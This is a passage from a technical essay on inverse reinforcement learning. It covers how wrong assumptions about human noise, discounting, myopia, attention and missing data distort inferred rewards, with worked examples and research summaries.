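| The pattern of errors, with the best action still the most common in every state | Yes for the Boltzmann model, not guaranteed for the soft model | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

"Not guaranteed" means that the learner gets at least one possible reward wrong, but not necessarily most of them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's work as showing that an incorrect behaviour model "almost always produces incorrect reward functions", which is a stronger claim than they prove.

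### Two nearly equal discount factors

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. In 2023 Skalse and Abate had expected small errors in the discount factor to be fairly harmless, because the best policies would presumably be similar.

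The argument relies on rewards that cancel out. Suppose someone can go to work directly or by way of a corner, and her discount factor is 0.94. Reward A gives her 940 for reaching the corner and takes away 1,000 for leaving it. Reward B takes away 940 for reaching the corner and gives her 1,000 for leaving it. Leaving comes one step later, so she discounts the 1,000 to 0.94 × 1,000 = 940, which cancels the 940 for reaching the corner. She therefore behaves the same way under A, under B, and with neither.

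At 0.95 the amounts no longer cancel. A makes the corner route worse by 10 and B makes it better by 10. With larger amounts, this difference can outweigh everything else in the reward, so A and B rank the policies in nearly opposite orders. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so a learner that assumes 0.95 infers the same reward, which cannot be close to both A and B. Moving the two discount factors closer together does not prevent this, because we can always choose larger amounts.

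A similar result holds when the learner assumes the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid on which a step to the right ends up straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives -1 for straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so a person will behave the same way under either. On a grid where steps never slip, a step to the right gets 1 under the first reward function and -1 under the second. A learner that wrongly assumes steps never slip cannot tell from the person's behaviour which of the two she has.

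They also show that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a small change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Someone who is nearly indifferent might choose the café 51% of the time, and a slight disturbance could lower that to 49%. The distance measures disagreement relative to how much the person has at stake, so it can be large even though someone who is nearly indifferent loses little in absolute terms when a helper picks the wrong breakfast.

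### Why the theorems do not conflict

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward values. Doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing any decision, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but imply opposite preferences. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is seldom realistic, and hardly examine when strong concavity holds.

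These objections are fair, but they show how both sets of theorems can be true. Strong concavity excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate use. If the model predicts the same behaviour for two rewards that differ only by amounts that cancel, the log-likelihood is flat along the line between them, so $c$ is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee.

The café problem has no such flat direction, because only one number is unknown. If the walker discounted by 0.94 and the learner assumed 0.95, the learner would infer a reward of 2.91 from her mornings at home instead of the true 3, so a small error in the discount factor does little harm here. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid their worst cases, provided the true reward is not ruled out. In the extreme case where only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor has no effect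 on which policies are best.

The practical risk therefore depends on how much the learner already knows about the reward. There is little room for rewards that cancel when the only unknown is a single price or landing position, but far more when the reward has millions of free parameters, like the one in Google Maps. The discount factor is also hard to determine, since economists' estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely. These are worst cases, though, and experiments have found smaller errors. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite Chan and colleagues' finding that the error falls as the model improves in a longer account of their theory, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

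### Fitting the noise level

Someone who cannot model the bias can still keep the noise model and choose $\beta$ carefully. Ghosal and colleagues make the best case for this. Their method starts with a calibration stage, in which the demonstrator pursues a reward the learner already knows. The learner finds the $\beta$ that best explains this behaviour, then uses it to infer unknown rewards.

The experiments tested the method on ten-by-ten grids of coloured squares, where the learner had to infer how much the demonstrator valued each of four colours. They compared a fitted $\beta$ with a default value of 1 and with an oracle that had an exact model of the bias. The score was regret, scaled so that 0 means planning with the inferred reward does as well as planning with the true reward, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

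Fitting $\beta$ reduced the regret for myopic demonstrators and for those who judged a route by its best moment. When demonstrators had both biases, the average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 with the oracle. Fitting made no difference for optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Their best $\beta$ varied considerably from one reward to another, so a value fitted in calibration did not suit other rewards. When the optimism was extreme, no combination of reward and $\beta$ described the behaviour well.

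Some of the benefit comes simply from being less confident. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. In the earlier example of ten mornings at home, a learner that assumed $\beta$ = 2 ended up at roughly 800 million to one against the true reward. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the same mornings would give odds of about 50 to one against it. Those odds still favor the wrong reward, but other evidence could overturn them. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when $\beta$ is uncertain. In the simulations with myopic demonstrators, lowering the default $\beta$ to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of the fitted method, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

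In the breakfast example, fitting $\beta$ did not correct the inferred reward, because the learner had to estimate both $\beta$ and the café's reward from the same mornings. Calibration avoids this problem by estimating $\beta$ from choices for which the reward is already known. Suppose the learner knows that the café is worth 3 and watches the hungry walker make the same number of choices from each starting point. The learner expects her to go to the café nearly every time, but she goes less than half the time, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero. The learner would then treat her later choices as random, which is better than being confidently wrong, but it would learn nothing from them about what she wants.

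The layout of the task probably matters too. The café is always the distant option, but on a grid where colours recur at different distances, a myopic person still heads for nearby squares of the colours she likes. Ghosal and colleagues also found a case like the breakfast example, with a discount factor of 0.1. The noise model could reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour almost perfectly, but it could do so equally well with nearly every candidate reward, and the fitted learner did worse than the oracle.

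They also tried the method on seven people. Each person saw five reward functions and, for each one, steered a marker across the grid five times and compared five pairs of routes. Steering was difficult because the game ran at six steps a second and the marker kept sliding if the player did nothing. The researchers fitted $\beta$ on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting improved the rewards inferred from steering ($p$ = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons ($p$ = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of question to ask ($p$ = 0.0001), since a learner that accounts for unreliable steering can ask for comparisons instead.

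The study is small, and each person contributed five trials, so the 35 results are not independent. The participants could also see the reward on the screen, and many of their mistakes were presumably slips under time pressure, the kind of error a noise model describes best. Calibration will often be difficult outside the laboratory because it requires people to pursue a goal that someone else gives them.

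Horter and colleagues propose letting $\beta$ vary from judgement to judgement when training language models on human feedback, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. If the learner likewise gave little weight to the walker's mornings at home, its estimate would move from 1.08 towards 1.58, which is high enough for a helper to order from the café. But the learner would first have to work out which of her choices were biased.

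## Telling a bias from noise in the data

After fitting a noisy-rational model, an analyst can look for signs of bias before choosing a bias to model. The model predicts the pattern of a person's errors as well as their number, and the data can contradict these predictions. These checks test the model of the person, not whether the inferred reward matches what the person wants.

### The order and direction of errors

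Suppose the walker goes through the park on sixteen mornings out of twenty. The noisy-rational model can match that number with a suitable $w$, but it treats every order of the twenty mornings as equally likely. Only five of the 4,845 possible orders have all sixteen park walks in an unbroken run, so independent noise would produce such a run about one time in a thousand. If her record shows one, perhaps she kept going through the park until she noticed that the lane had reopened.

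This check works only if her choices vary. If she goes through the park every morning, there is no order to examine, and the model fits her choices with a large $w$. The analyst can then recognise the repeated choice as an error only by knowing the reward from another source, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration stage.

Random errors should also fall in both directions. In the breakfast example, the learner that keeps $\beta$ at 2 predicts the overall rate of café mornings to within about one percentage point, but its predictions are far too high for the distant café and far too low for the near one.

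### Fitting the reward in pieces

A proper breakfast should be worth the same to her wherever she starts, so the analyst can fit the reward separately at each distance and compare the estimates. With $\beta$ fixed at 2, the estimates from one and three streets away already disagreed, and the estimate from two streets away falls between them at 0.83.

A learner that also fits $\beta$ needs data from two distances for each estimate. Data from one and three streets give a reward of 1.10 and a $\beta$ of 22, while data from three and six streets give a reward of 0.92 and a $\beta$ of about 6. If the noisy-rational model were right, the two sets of estimates would differ only by sampling error.

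The same comparison works for wording and odds. A shop that offers £5 off for cash and a shop that adds £5 for cards can charge identical prices, so a customer's inferred rewards should be the same in both. If they differ, she may be counting gains and losses from a reference point. Once the learner has allowed for the odds, it should also infer the same reward from a guaranteed prize as from a one-in-ten chance of that prize.

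### Six streets from the café

The most demanding check is to predict choices in a setting unlike the ones the learner has seen. Suppose the walker stays at a friend's home, which is six streets from the café and also has a stall at the door. In the morning, the café is worth 0.5⁶ × 3 = 0.047 to her, so she goes there about 13% of the time. The model fitted to her choices at one and three streets predicts about 1.5%.

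| Streets to the café | How often she goes | Fitted noise model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (used in fitting) | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 38% | 46% |
| 3 (used in fitting) | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 13% | 1.5% |

Over twenty mornings she would typically make two or three trips to the café. Under the fitted model, the chance of three or more trips is about 0.3%. Testing the model on held-out mornings from home and her sister's flat would not have exposed the problem, because its predictions are right for both places. Mornings at two streets would expose it eventually, but a morning at six streets gives on average about twelve times as much evidence against the model. Tests are more useful where the predictions of the noise model and a plausible bias differ most.

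A failed prediction shows that the model is wrong but not why. An analyst who suspects a particular bias can fit a model that includes it and see whether that model predicts better.

### Drivers who overlook the ice

The noise model fitted the mornings in its training data, but *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where even a flexible IRL learner could not fit the data it was trained on. The demonstrator is a simulated driver on a small grid. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 1 or 2 for each move. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car on it slips left or right with probability 0.4.

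The driver has limited attention. At the start of a trip, she picks a set of objects $C$ to keep in mind, then plans as well as possible as though nothing else were on the road. The probability of each set is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)\big)$$

Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is the reward her plan would earn on the real road, which includes the objects she overlooked. The term $|C|$ counts the objects in the set, because each one takes effort to keep in mind. The bias term $H_\lambda$ adds a weight for each object in the set, depending on its kind. (These weights are also written $\lambda$ but are unrelated to loss aversion.) If the weight for ice is −10, she tends to notice a patch only when overlooking it would lower her reward by more than about 11 points, 10 for the bias and 1 for the effort. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' illustrations, a driver with this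 weight crosses the first of two ice patches but avoids the second. With a weight of −100, she crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

The researchers generated 100 trips by a driver with a weight of −10 for ice and gave them, along with the true rewards, to an IRL learner that assumed full attention. The learner could explain her behaviour by adding a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between cones. It could also fit $\beta$, the discount factor and a rate of completely random moves. The best-fitting policy was still much noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted policy crossed the first and largely avoided the second. This is probably because a driver who is rewarded for crossing ice still knows that it is slippery, so the bonus has to outweigh a risk that differs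 between the patches, whereas the real driver was not weighing that risk.

OwnYourAI's commercial summary of the study, under the same title, gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) as 513 for standard IRL and 265 for the attention model. If those totals cover all 100 trips, the attention model made a typical trip about twelve times as probable as standard IRL did. The attention model had a large advantage because it had generated the data. Banerjee and colleagues had also looked for a road on which added rewards would fall short, so their result proves that such roads exist but does not show how common they are.

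Banerjee and colleagues also tried to recover the attention weights of 1,000 simulated drivers, each with 125 trips. They recovered the weights for ice and cones fairly well, but not the weight for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that drivers notice it whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about the bias. A second test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, with simulated drivers who could each keep only one other vehicle in mind. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate what drew a driver's attention. These results all assume that the reward is known. Inferring the reward and the attention weights together is harder, and the researchers left it for later work, along with tests on real drivers.

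### A prior over whole policies

The attention model is only useful to someone who already suspects inattention. Laidlaw and Dragan's model of people who settle on a whole policy, the Boltzmann policy distribution, does not require the analyst to name a bias. Its prior is

$$p(\pi) \propto \mu(\pi)\, \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $\mu$ is a starting distribution. In Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments, $\mu$ gives more weight to people who nearly always do the same thing in the same state. Each observed action then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

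We can apply this to the walker at the fork, with their setting for $\mu$, $\beta$ = 1 and nothing extra in the park. The noisy-rational model gives a 15% probability that she takes the park, whatever she did before. Under the policy distribution, the probability starts at 23%, rises to 73% after she takes the park one morning and reaches 94% after four such mornings.

The policy distribution also changes how much repeated behaviour reveals about the reward. At $w$ = 0 the park is worse by 1.71, and at $w$ = 3.42 it is better by 1.71. After ten consecutive park mornings, the noisy-rational learner favours the higher value by about 27 million to one. A learner that used the policy distribution would favour it by about 5 to 1, roughly the noisy-rational learner's odds after one morning. If she is only following a habit, those odds still favour the wrong reward, but they are weak enough for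 other evidence to overturn.

Computing the distribution is hard because a policy covers every state. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy, so that each list represents a different simulated person. They then trained a second network on 50,000 of these simulated people to predict a person's next action from the earlier ones. Neither step used human data, although both required the reward.

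The predictions were tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The noisy-rational model did no better than chance on any of the three kitchen layouts. The policy distribution did nearly as well on all three as a model trained to imitate recordings of other players, and it adapted to each person within a game of about three minutes. In each layout, a player kept making the same poor move in the same position. The policy distribution learned to predict that move, while the noisy-rational model kept predicting a different one.

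Robots trained with simulated people drawn from the distribution also did better than robots trained with noisy-rational partners, though the test partner was itself a simulation built from human data. Surprisingly, letting the robot remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that robots with this memory are harder to train.

The policy distribution still assumes that people are usually close to optimal, so it gives a low prior probability to a habit that loses a lot of reward. It also predicts that an error will recur but doesn't explain the error. Laidlaw and Dragan expected better predictions to lead to better reward inference, but left that to future work.

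*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes errors less uniform in a way that is easier to compute. It replaces the single $\beta$ with one that varies by state, so a person can be more careful at some junctions than at others. But no positive value of $\beta$ can make a worse action more likely than a better one, so this model cannot describe someone who usually takes the wrong turn.

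*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding the aspects of a task that a person neglected while teaching a robot. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee, for example, might keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The robot detects neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, discards what it had inferred about them, and asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ in those features. In simulation, this recovered the reward 13% better than a standard method after five questions. If the robot wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and has to relearn it. A study with twelve participants also found an improvement, but the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the robot could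 detect them itself.

### A bias, or something the record left out

The checks can also fail because the learner's reward leaves something out. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. The data fit that explanation and the true one equally well. Benac and colleagues think the choice between them should depend on whether the analyst trusts the records or the doctors more.

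Their own method assumes that the doctors' decisions were close to optimal. It first fits an ordinary reward, then finds the smallest adjustment for each patient that makes the treatment look close to optimal. For low blood pressure in intensive care, the ordinary reward matched 63% of real treatment decisions and the adjusted one 89%. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the figures were 55% and 90%. So the adjustments can explain nearly any behaviour, and the good fit is not evidence that the doctors were right. The size of the adjustments is more informative, since they were more than twice as large when only the time was available. If an implausible amount of information would have to be missing to explain the decisions, an analyst has some reason to suspect the doctors' judgement.

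This method is similar to the Boltzmann policy distribution. Both attach a hidden quantity to each record to explain why one person consistently acts differently from another in what looks like the same situation. Laidlaw and Dragan put this quantity in the policy, where it represents a habit, while Benac and colleagues put it in the reward, where it represents a reason.

A missing feature can imitate a systematic bias exactly. Imagine a second woman who also values the café at 3 and the roll at 1, with $\beta$ = 2, but discounts by 0.95 even in the morning. She hates crowds, and the streets are busier near the café. Walking the last street costs her 1.35, the one before it 0.675, and so on, halving with each street further out. From three streets away, the café is worth

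$$0.95^3 \times 3 - (0.3375 + 0.95 \times 0.675 + 0.95^2 \times 1.35) = 0.375$$

which is exactly what it is worth to the hungry walker. The two values agree at every other distance too, so both women go to the café 22% of the time from three streets away and 13% from six. The plain noise model fails the same checks for both, and a learner that adds myopia fits exactly as well as one that adds crowds.

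A helper needs to know which woman it is dealing with. Having the breakfast delivered would suit both. Persuading her to walk there from home would please the hungry walker, at least judged by what she wants in the evening, but it would be a mistake with the woman who hates crowds, who is better off with the roll.

An analyst could tell the two women apart on a public holiday, when the streets are empty. The hungry walker would still go to the café from home on 22% of mornings, and the other woman would go on 96%. But the analyst would only look at holidays after thinking of crowds, and there may be other relevant features that nobody has thought of. Observing more environments does not solve the problem in general either, because *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that behaviour alone cannot be split uniquely into a reward and a planner.

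## Modelling short-sighted and time-inconsistent choices

A learner cannot separate a person's reward from her planner using behaviour alone, so it has to start from a specific model of any bias it accounts for. Models of short-sightedness differ in how quickly the weight of a reward falls with delay, and in whether the person foresees her own impatience.

### Three kinds of myopia

Chan and colleagues simulate myopia with a low discount factor, with a short planning horizon and with hyperbolic discounting. In their usual forms, these give a reward at delay $d$ the weights

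$$\gamma^d, \qquad \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d \le n\\ 0 & \text{if } d > n\end{cases} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+kd}$$

With a low discount factor, every extra step of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. With a horizon of $n$ steps, only rewards within the horizon count, and they count in full. Under hyperbolic discounting, $k$ sets the steepness. At $k = 1$, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, but the step from nine to ten removes only 9% of what is left.

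The hungry walker in the breakfast example has a low discount factor. The table shows how often she would go to the café under each model if the café is worth 3, the roll at the door is worth 1 and $\beta$ = 2.

| Streets to the café | Discount factor 0.5 | Horizon of two streets | Hyperbolic, $k$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 98% | 73% |
| 2 | 38% | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 12% | 38% |
| 6 | 13% | 12% | 24% |

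A learner that saw her only from one street away could not tell a low discount factor from hyperbolic discounting. Hong and colleagues' error bound for myopia covers only errors in the discount factor, so it does not apply to the other two columns.

Hyperbolic discounting is also awkward to compute because it does not fit the ordinary Bellman equation, which discounts future value by the same factor at every step. Chan and colleagues instead replace $r + \gamma V$ with $(r+V)/(1+kV)$, where $V$ is the value of the next state. If a single reward $R$ lies $d$ steps away, applying this rule $d$ times gives $R/(1+kdR)$. This value is hyperbolic in the delay, but a larger reward loses a greater fraction of its value over the same delay, which does not happen with the standard weight $1/(1+kd)$.

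### A hundred dollars now or 110 tomorrow

Evans and colleagues use the plain weight and illustrate it with a choice between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars tomorrow. With $k$ = 1 and delay in days, tomorrow's 110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the 100. If we push both payments back 30 days, the 100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the 110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. The two options tie when the smaller payment is nine days away, and after that she prefers the smaller payment, even though the amounts and dates are the same.

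A constant discount factor never produces this reversal, because the later payment is always worth $1.1\gamma$ times the earlier one, whether the choice is about today or next month. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 1955 proof that only exponential discounting has this consistency. An agent with a short horizon therefore also changes its plans as new rewards come within that horizon.

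The breakfast example used two discount factors, 0.95 for the evening and 0.5 for the morning, but a single hyperbolic rule can produce the same reversal. Suppose $k$ = 1 and the evening is 100 steps before the walker sets out for a café three streets away. In the evening, the café is worth 3/104 and the roll 1/101, so she prefers the café by nearly three to one. In the morning, the café is worth 3/4 and the roll 1, so she prefers the roll.

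Economists often use a simpler approximation, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward gets weight 1, and a reward $d$ steps away gets weight $b\,\delta^d$, where $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor and $b$ is a present-bias factor below 1. (Economists usually write $\beta$ for $b$.) With $b$ = 0.7 and $\delta$ close to 1, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth about 77 dollars now, so the person prefers 100 dollars today. If both rewards are moved a month later, they are worth about 77 and 70 dollars, so the person prefers to wait the extra day for the 110.

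### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

People whose preferences will change do not always expect the change. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who assumes she will keep to today's priorities, from a sophisticated planner, who correctly predicts her future choices. Their example is a walk past a doughnut shop to a vegetarian café.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to the walker and lunch at the café is worth 28, with $k = 1$. The nearest doughnut shop is two steps from her home, in another direction. The short route to the café takes five steps and passes a second doughnut shop after three. A longer route takes seven steps and passes neither shop.

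| | Nearest doughnut shop | Second doughnut shop | Café, short route | Café, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from home | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Value when she sets out | 3.33 | 2.50 | 4.67 | 3.50 |
| Value at the second shop's door | | 10 | 9.33 | |

If she is naive, she sets out for the café by the short route but buys a doughnut when she reaches the second shop. Someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop. If she is sophisticated, she knows that the short route will end in a doughnut, which is worth only 2.50 to her at the start, so she takes the long route, which is worth 3.50.

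Leaving out uncertainty about the world, Evans and colleagues' recursion is

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $d$ counts how far ahead the planner is looking. Her actual choices follow the noisy-rational formula with $d$ = 0. The two types differ only in how they predict the next action, $a'$. The naive planner imagines choosing it by $Q_{d+1}$, with the delay still counted from today. The sophisticated planner imagines choosing it by $Q_0$, with the delay reset to zero, as it will be when she gets there. At the second shop, the naive walker expects to compare 2.50 with 4.67, and the sophisticated one expects to compare 10 with 9.33.

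Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who sticks to the plan she made at the start. In their example, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit of 30 comes a step after that. With $k$ = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the planner has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A resolute planner joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins.

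The two types do not always behave differently. If we remove the nearest doughnut shop and the long route, both walkers end up at the same counter, one because she gave in and the other because she knew she would. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes a similar two-period case, in which both types make the same poor choice for different reasons. To tell the types apart, a learner needs situations in which the agent can avoid temptation.

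### Inferring the bias together with the reward

Evans and colleagues' learner does not need to know which type of planner it is watching. It treats the person's rewards $r$, her beliefs $p$ about which restaurants are open, her discounting $k$, her type $Y$ and her rationality $\beta$ as unknown, and applies Bayes' rule to all five at once:

$$P(r,p,k,Y,\beta \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid r,p,k,Y,\beta)\; P(r,p,k,Y,\beta)$$

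The type can also be "no discounting", so the learner may conclude that she has no bias. Each unknown has a uniform prior over a bounded range. Evans and colleagues wrote the planner as a short program, divided each continuous quantity into a grid and computed the probability of every combination. This is feasible for a small map with a few restaurants.

If the learner's model treats the walker's beliefs as accurate, there are two main explanations for why she heads for the café and ends up at the second doughnut shop. Either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not enough more for her to resist the doughnuts on the way. With the numbers above and little noise, it has to be worth between two and three doughnuts. A sophisticated planner would take the detour only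 if the café were worth between 2.67 and 3 doughnuts. Below that range she would go straight to the nearest shop, and above it she could safely take the short route.

These narrow ranges count against the explanation, because an explanation that works for more values receives more probability. If the learner's prior allows the café to be worth anything from zero to five doughnuts, the naive planner takes the observed path for only a fifth of those values, and the sophisticated planner makes the detour for only a fifteenth. When the person's beliefs are also unknown, the learner has to include other possibilities: she might not have known about the nearest doughnut shop, or she might have taken the long route to reach a noodle shop that she wrongly thought was open. One walk is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right, so the posterior still gives each of them some probability.

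A learner can infer more from several walks. In one test, the learner saw a person go to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) to her preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The results differ because of the detour, which a sophisticated planner who wants the café has a reason to take.

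A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, and it is higher if the learner's prior gives less weight to very noisy behaviour. The result shows that counting visits can suggest the wrong preference, but a helper would need more evidence before steering anyone away from doughnuts.

### What agreement with human judges can show

The person on the map is invented, so Evans and colleagues could not check the model's inferences against her real preferences. They instead compared them with the inferences of people who saw the same walks, reasoning that people are good at reading each other's preferences in familiar situations.

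The first experiment had 120 participants. They knew that the walker had accurate beliefs, and had seen two earlier walks that suggested she liked the café. One group then saw the walk that ended at the doughnut shop, and the other saw the detour. Participants rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation was rated highest for the doughnut shop walk, and avoiding temptation was rated highest for the detour. The other explanations included wanting variety and enjoying a long walk.

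In the second experiment, participants were told nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive walk and 40 for the detour. Their three most common explanations were also the model's top three. Both the participants and the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over time inconsistency, as we would expect, since time inconsistency fits the behaviour for only a few parameter values.

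The third experiment used the three walks with two doughnut visits. Of 50 participants, 54% thought that the person preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 0.59. The reported margin of 7 percentage points puts an even split within range, so this is weak evidence that people lean towards the café. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is a share of participants and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If every participant were 59% confident in the café, all 50 would choose it.

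Agreement with human judges supports the claim that people find the model's explanations natural, but it cannot show that the inferred preferences are correct. If people too readily attribute others' lunch choices to temptation, a model that matches their judgments will repeat the mistake. Evans and colleagues made it a priority to find a standard other than human inferences.

### When behaviour reveals the discount factor

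In their survey, Rawat and Rust note that econometricians still often assume the discount factor is known. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give 0.95 as a typical value. Econometricians make this assumption because, without restrictions on the reward, any discount factor can be paired with a reward that reproduces the choices exactly.

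Abbring and Daljord study the case where the analyst knows that two situations offer the same immediate rewards and differ only in what comes later. Any difference in behaviour must then be due to later rewards, and its size indicates how much the person values the future. Studies of game consoles use this idea when they assume that the expected quality of later releases affects a buyer's decision today without changing what she currently gets from a console.

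The breakfast example shows how such a restriction works. Suppose the learner knows that a café breakfast is worth the same wherever the walker starts, and that the roll is worth 1, but does not know the café's reward $R$, her discount factor $\gamma$ or $\beta$. From $j$ streets away, her log-odds of choosing the café are $\beta(\gamma^j R - 1)$. The hungry walker's log-odds are 1, −0.5 and −1.25 at one, two and three streets. They fall by 1.5 and then by 0.75, and in this model each fall is $\gamma$ times the one before, so $\gamma$ = 0.5. Substituting this into the log-odds gives $\beta$ = 2 and $R$ = 3, and all three values are correct.

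The method can fail when its assumptions are wrong. The woman who hates crowds makes the same choices, so the learner would assign her a discount factor of 0.5 too, although hers is 0.95. The learner can also assume the wrong form of discounting. The hyperbolic walker's log-odds in the first table are 1, 0 and −0.5. The second drop is half the first, so a learner that assumes a constant discount factor fits all three perfectly with $\gamma$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 1 and a café reward of 4 instead of 3. From six streets away it would predict 28% café mornings when the true figure is 24%, a difference that would take hundreds of mornings to notice.

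Even a correct restriction may leave several possible discount factors. Suppose an action brings a benefit after one step and an equal cost after two, so its value is proportional to $\gamma - \gamma^2$. This is 0.21 for both $\gamma$ = 0.3 and $\gamma$ = 0.7, because a short-sighted person discounts both the benefit and the cost heavily, while for a far-sighted person the cost offsets most of the benefit. Abbring and Daljord prove that one restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, provided we exclude values near 1. They show that the discount factor is unique for stopping problems and for renewal problems, in which one action, such as replacing a bus engine, resets the situation.

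Present bias adds another unknown. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov study sophisticated planners with quasi-hyperbolic discounting in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). Two restrictions usually narrow the present-bias factor $b$ and the discount factor $\delta$ to a finite set, but with realistic amounts of data only their product is easy to estimate. For example, $b = 0.7$ with $\delta = 0.95$ gives tomorrow the same weight as $b = 0.95$ with $\delta = 0.7$. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for more direct evidence, such as preference reversals or a willingness to restrict one's own future choices.

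Observing several people is another source of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the demonstrators share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. Each extra demonstrator adds one equation per action in each state, but only one unknown per state plus her discount factor. In three small simulated tasks with three demonstrators, Yao and colleagues searched the possible discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination was compatible with any reward. With two demonstrators in the simplest task, every combination was compatible with some reward, and about 40% of those rewards transferred badly to new tasks.

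Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors, but the results with two demonstrators don't support so strong a claim. One of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms ranked the demonstrators correctly by patience but did not recover their discount factors. Assuming that the demonstrators share a reward is also a strong assumption. If one doctor takes patients off a ventilator sooner than another, she may discount the future more heavily, or she may worry more about the harm the ventilator does.

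Knowing exactly how a person discounts is still not enough to identify her reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, some rewards produce identical behaviour in a hyperbolic planner but lead to different plans under a constant discount factor, unless the two rules discount the first step equally. This again happens because rewards can cancel. With $k$ = 1, a bonus of 500 now and an unavoidable charge of 1,000 at the next step have no effect on her choices, but at a discount factor of 0.95 they add up to a loss of 450. This is a problem for a helper meant to learn from her impatient choices and then plan by her patient ones. As with a wrong discount factor, ruling out some rewards in advance may help.

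### Estimates from tax returns and chores

In *Procrastination in the Field*, Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017) looked for present bias in when about 22,000 low-income Americans filed their tax returns. They used a dynamic discrete choice model to predict when people would file if they discounted exponentially. Actual behaviour departed substantially from the prediction, particularly as the deadline approached. The later version reports that present bias fits the data better, and it also tests both theories on held-out data.

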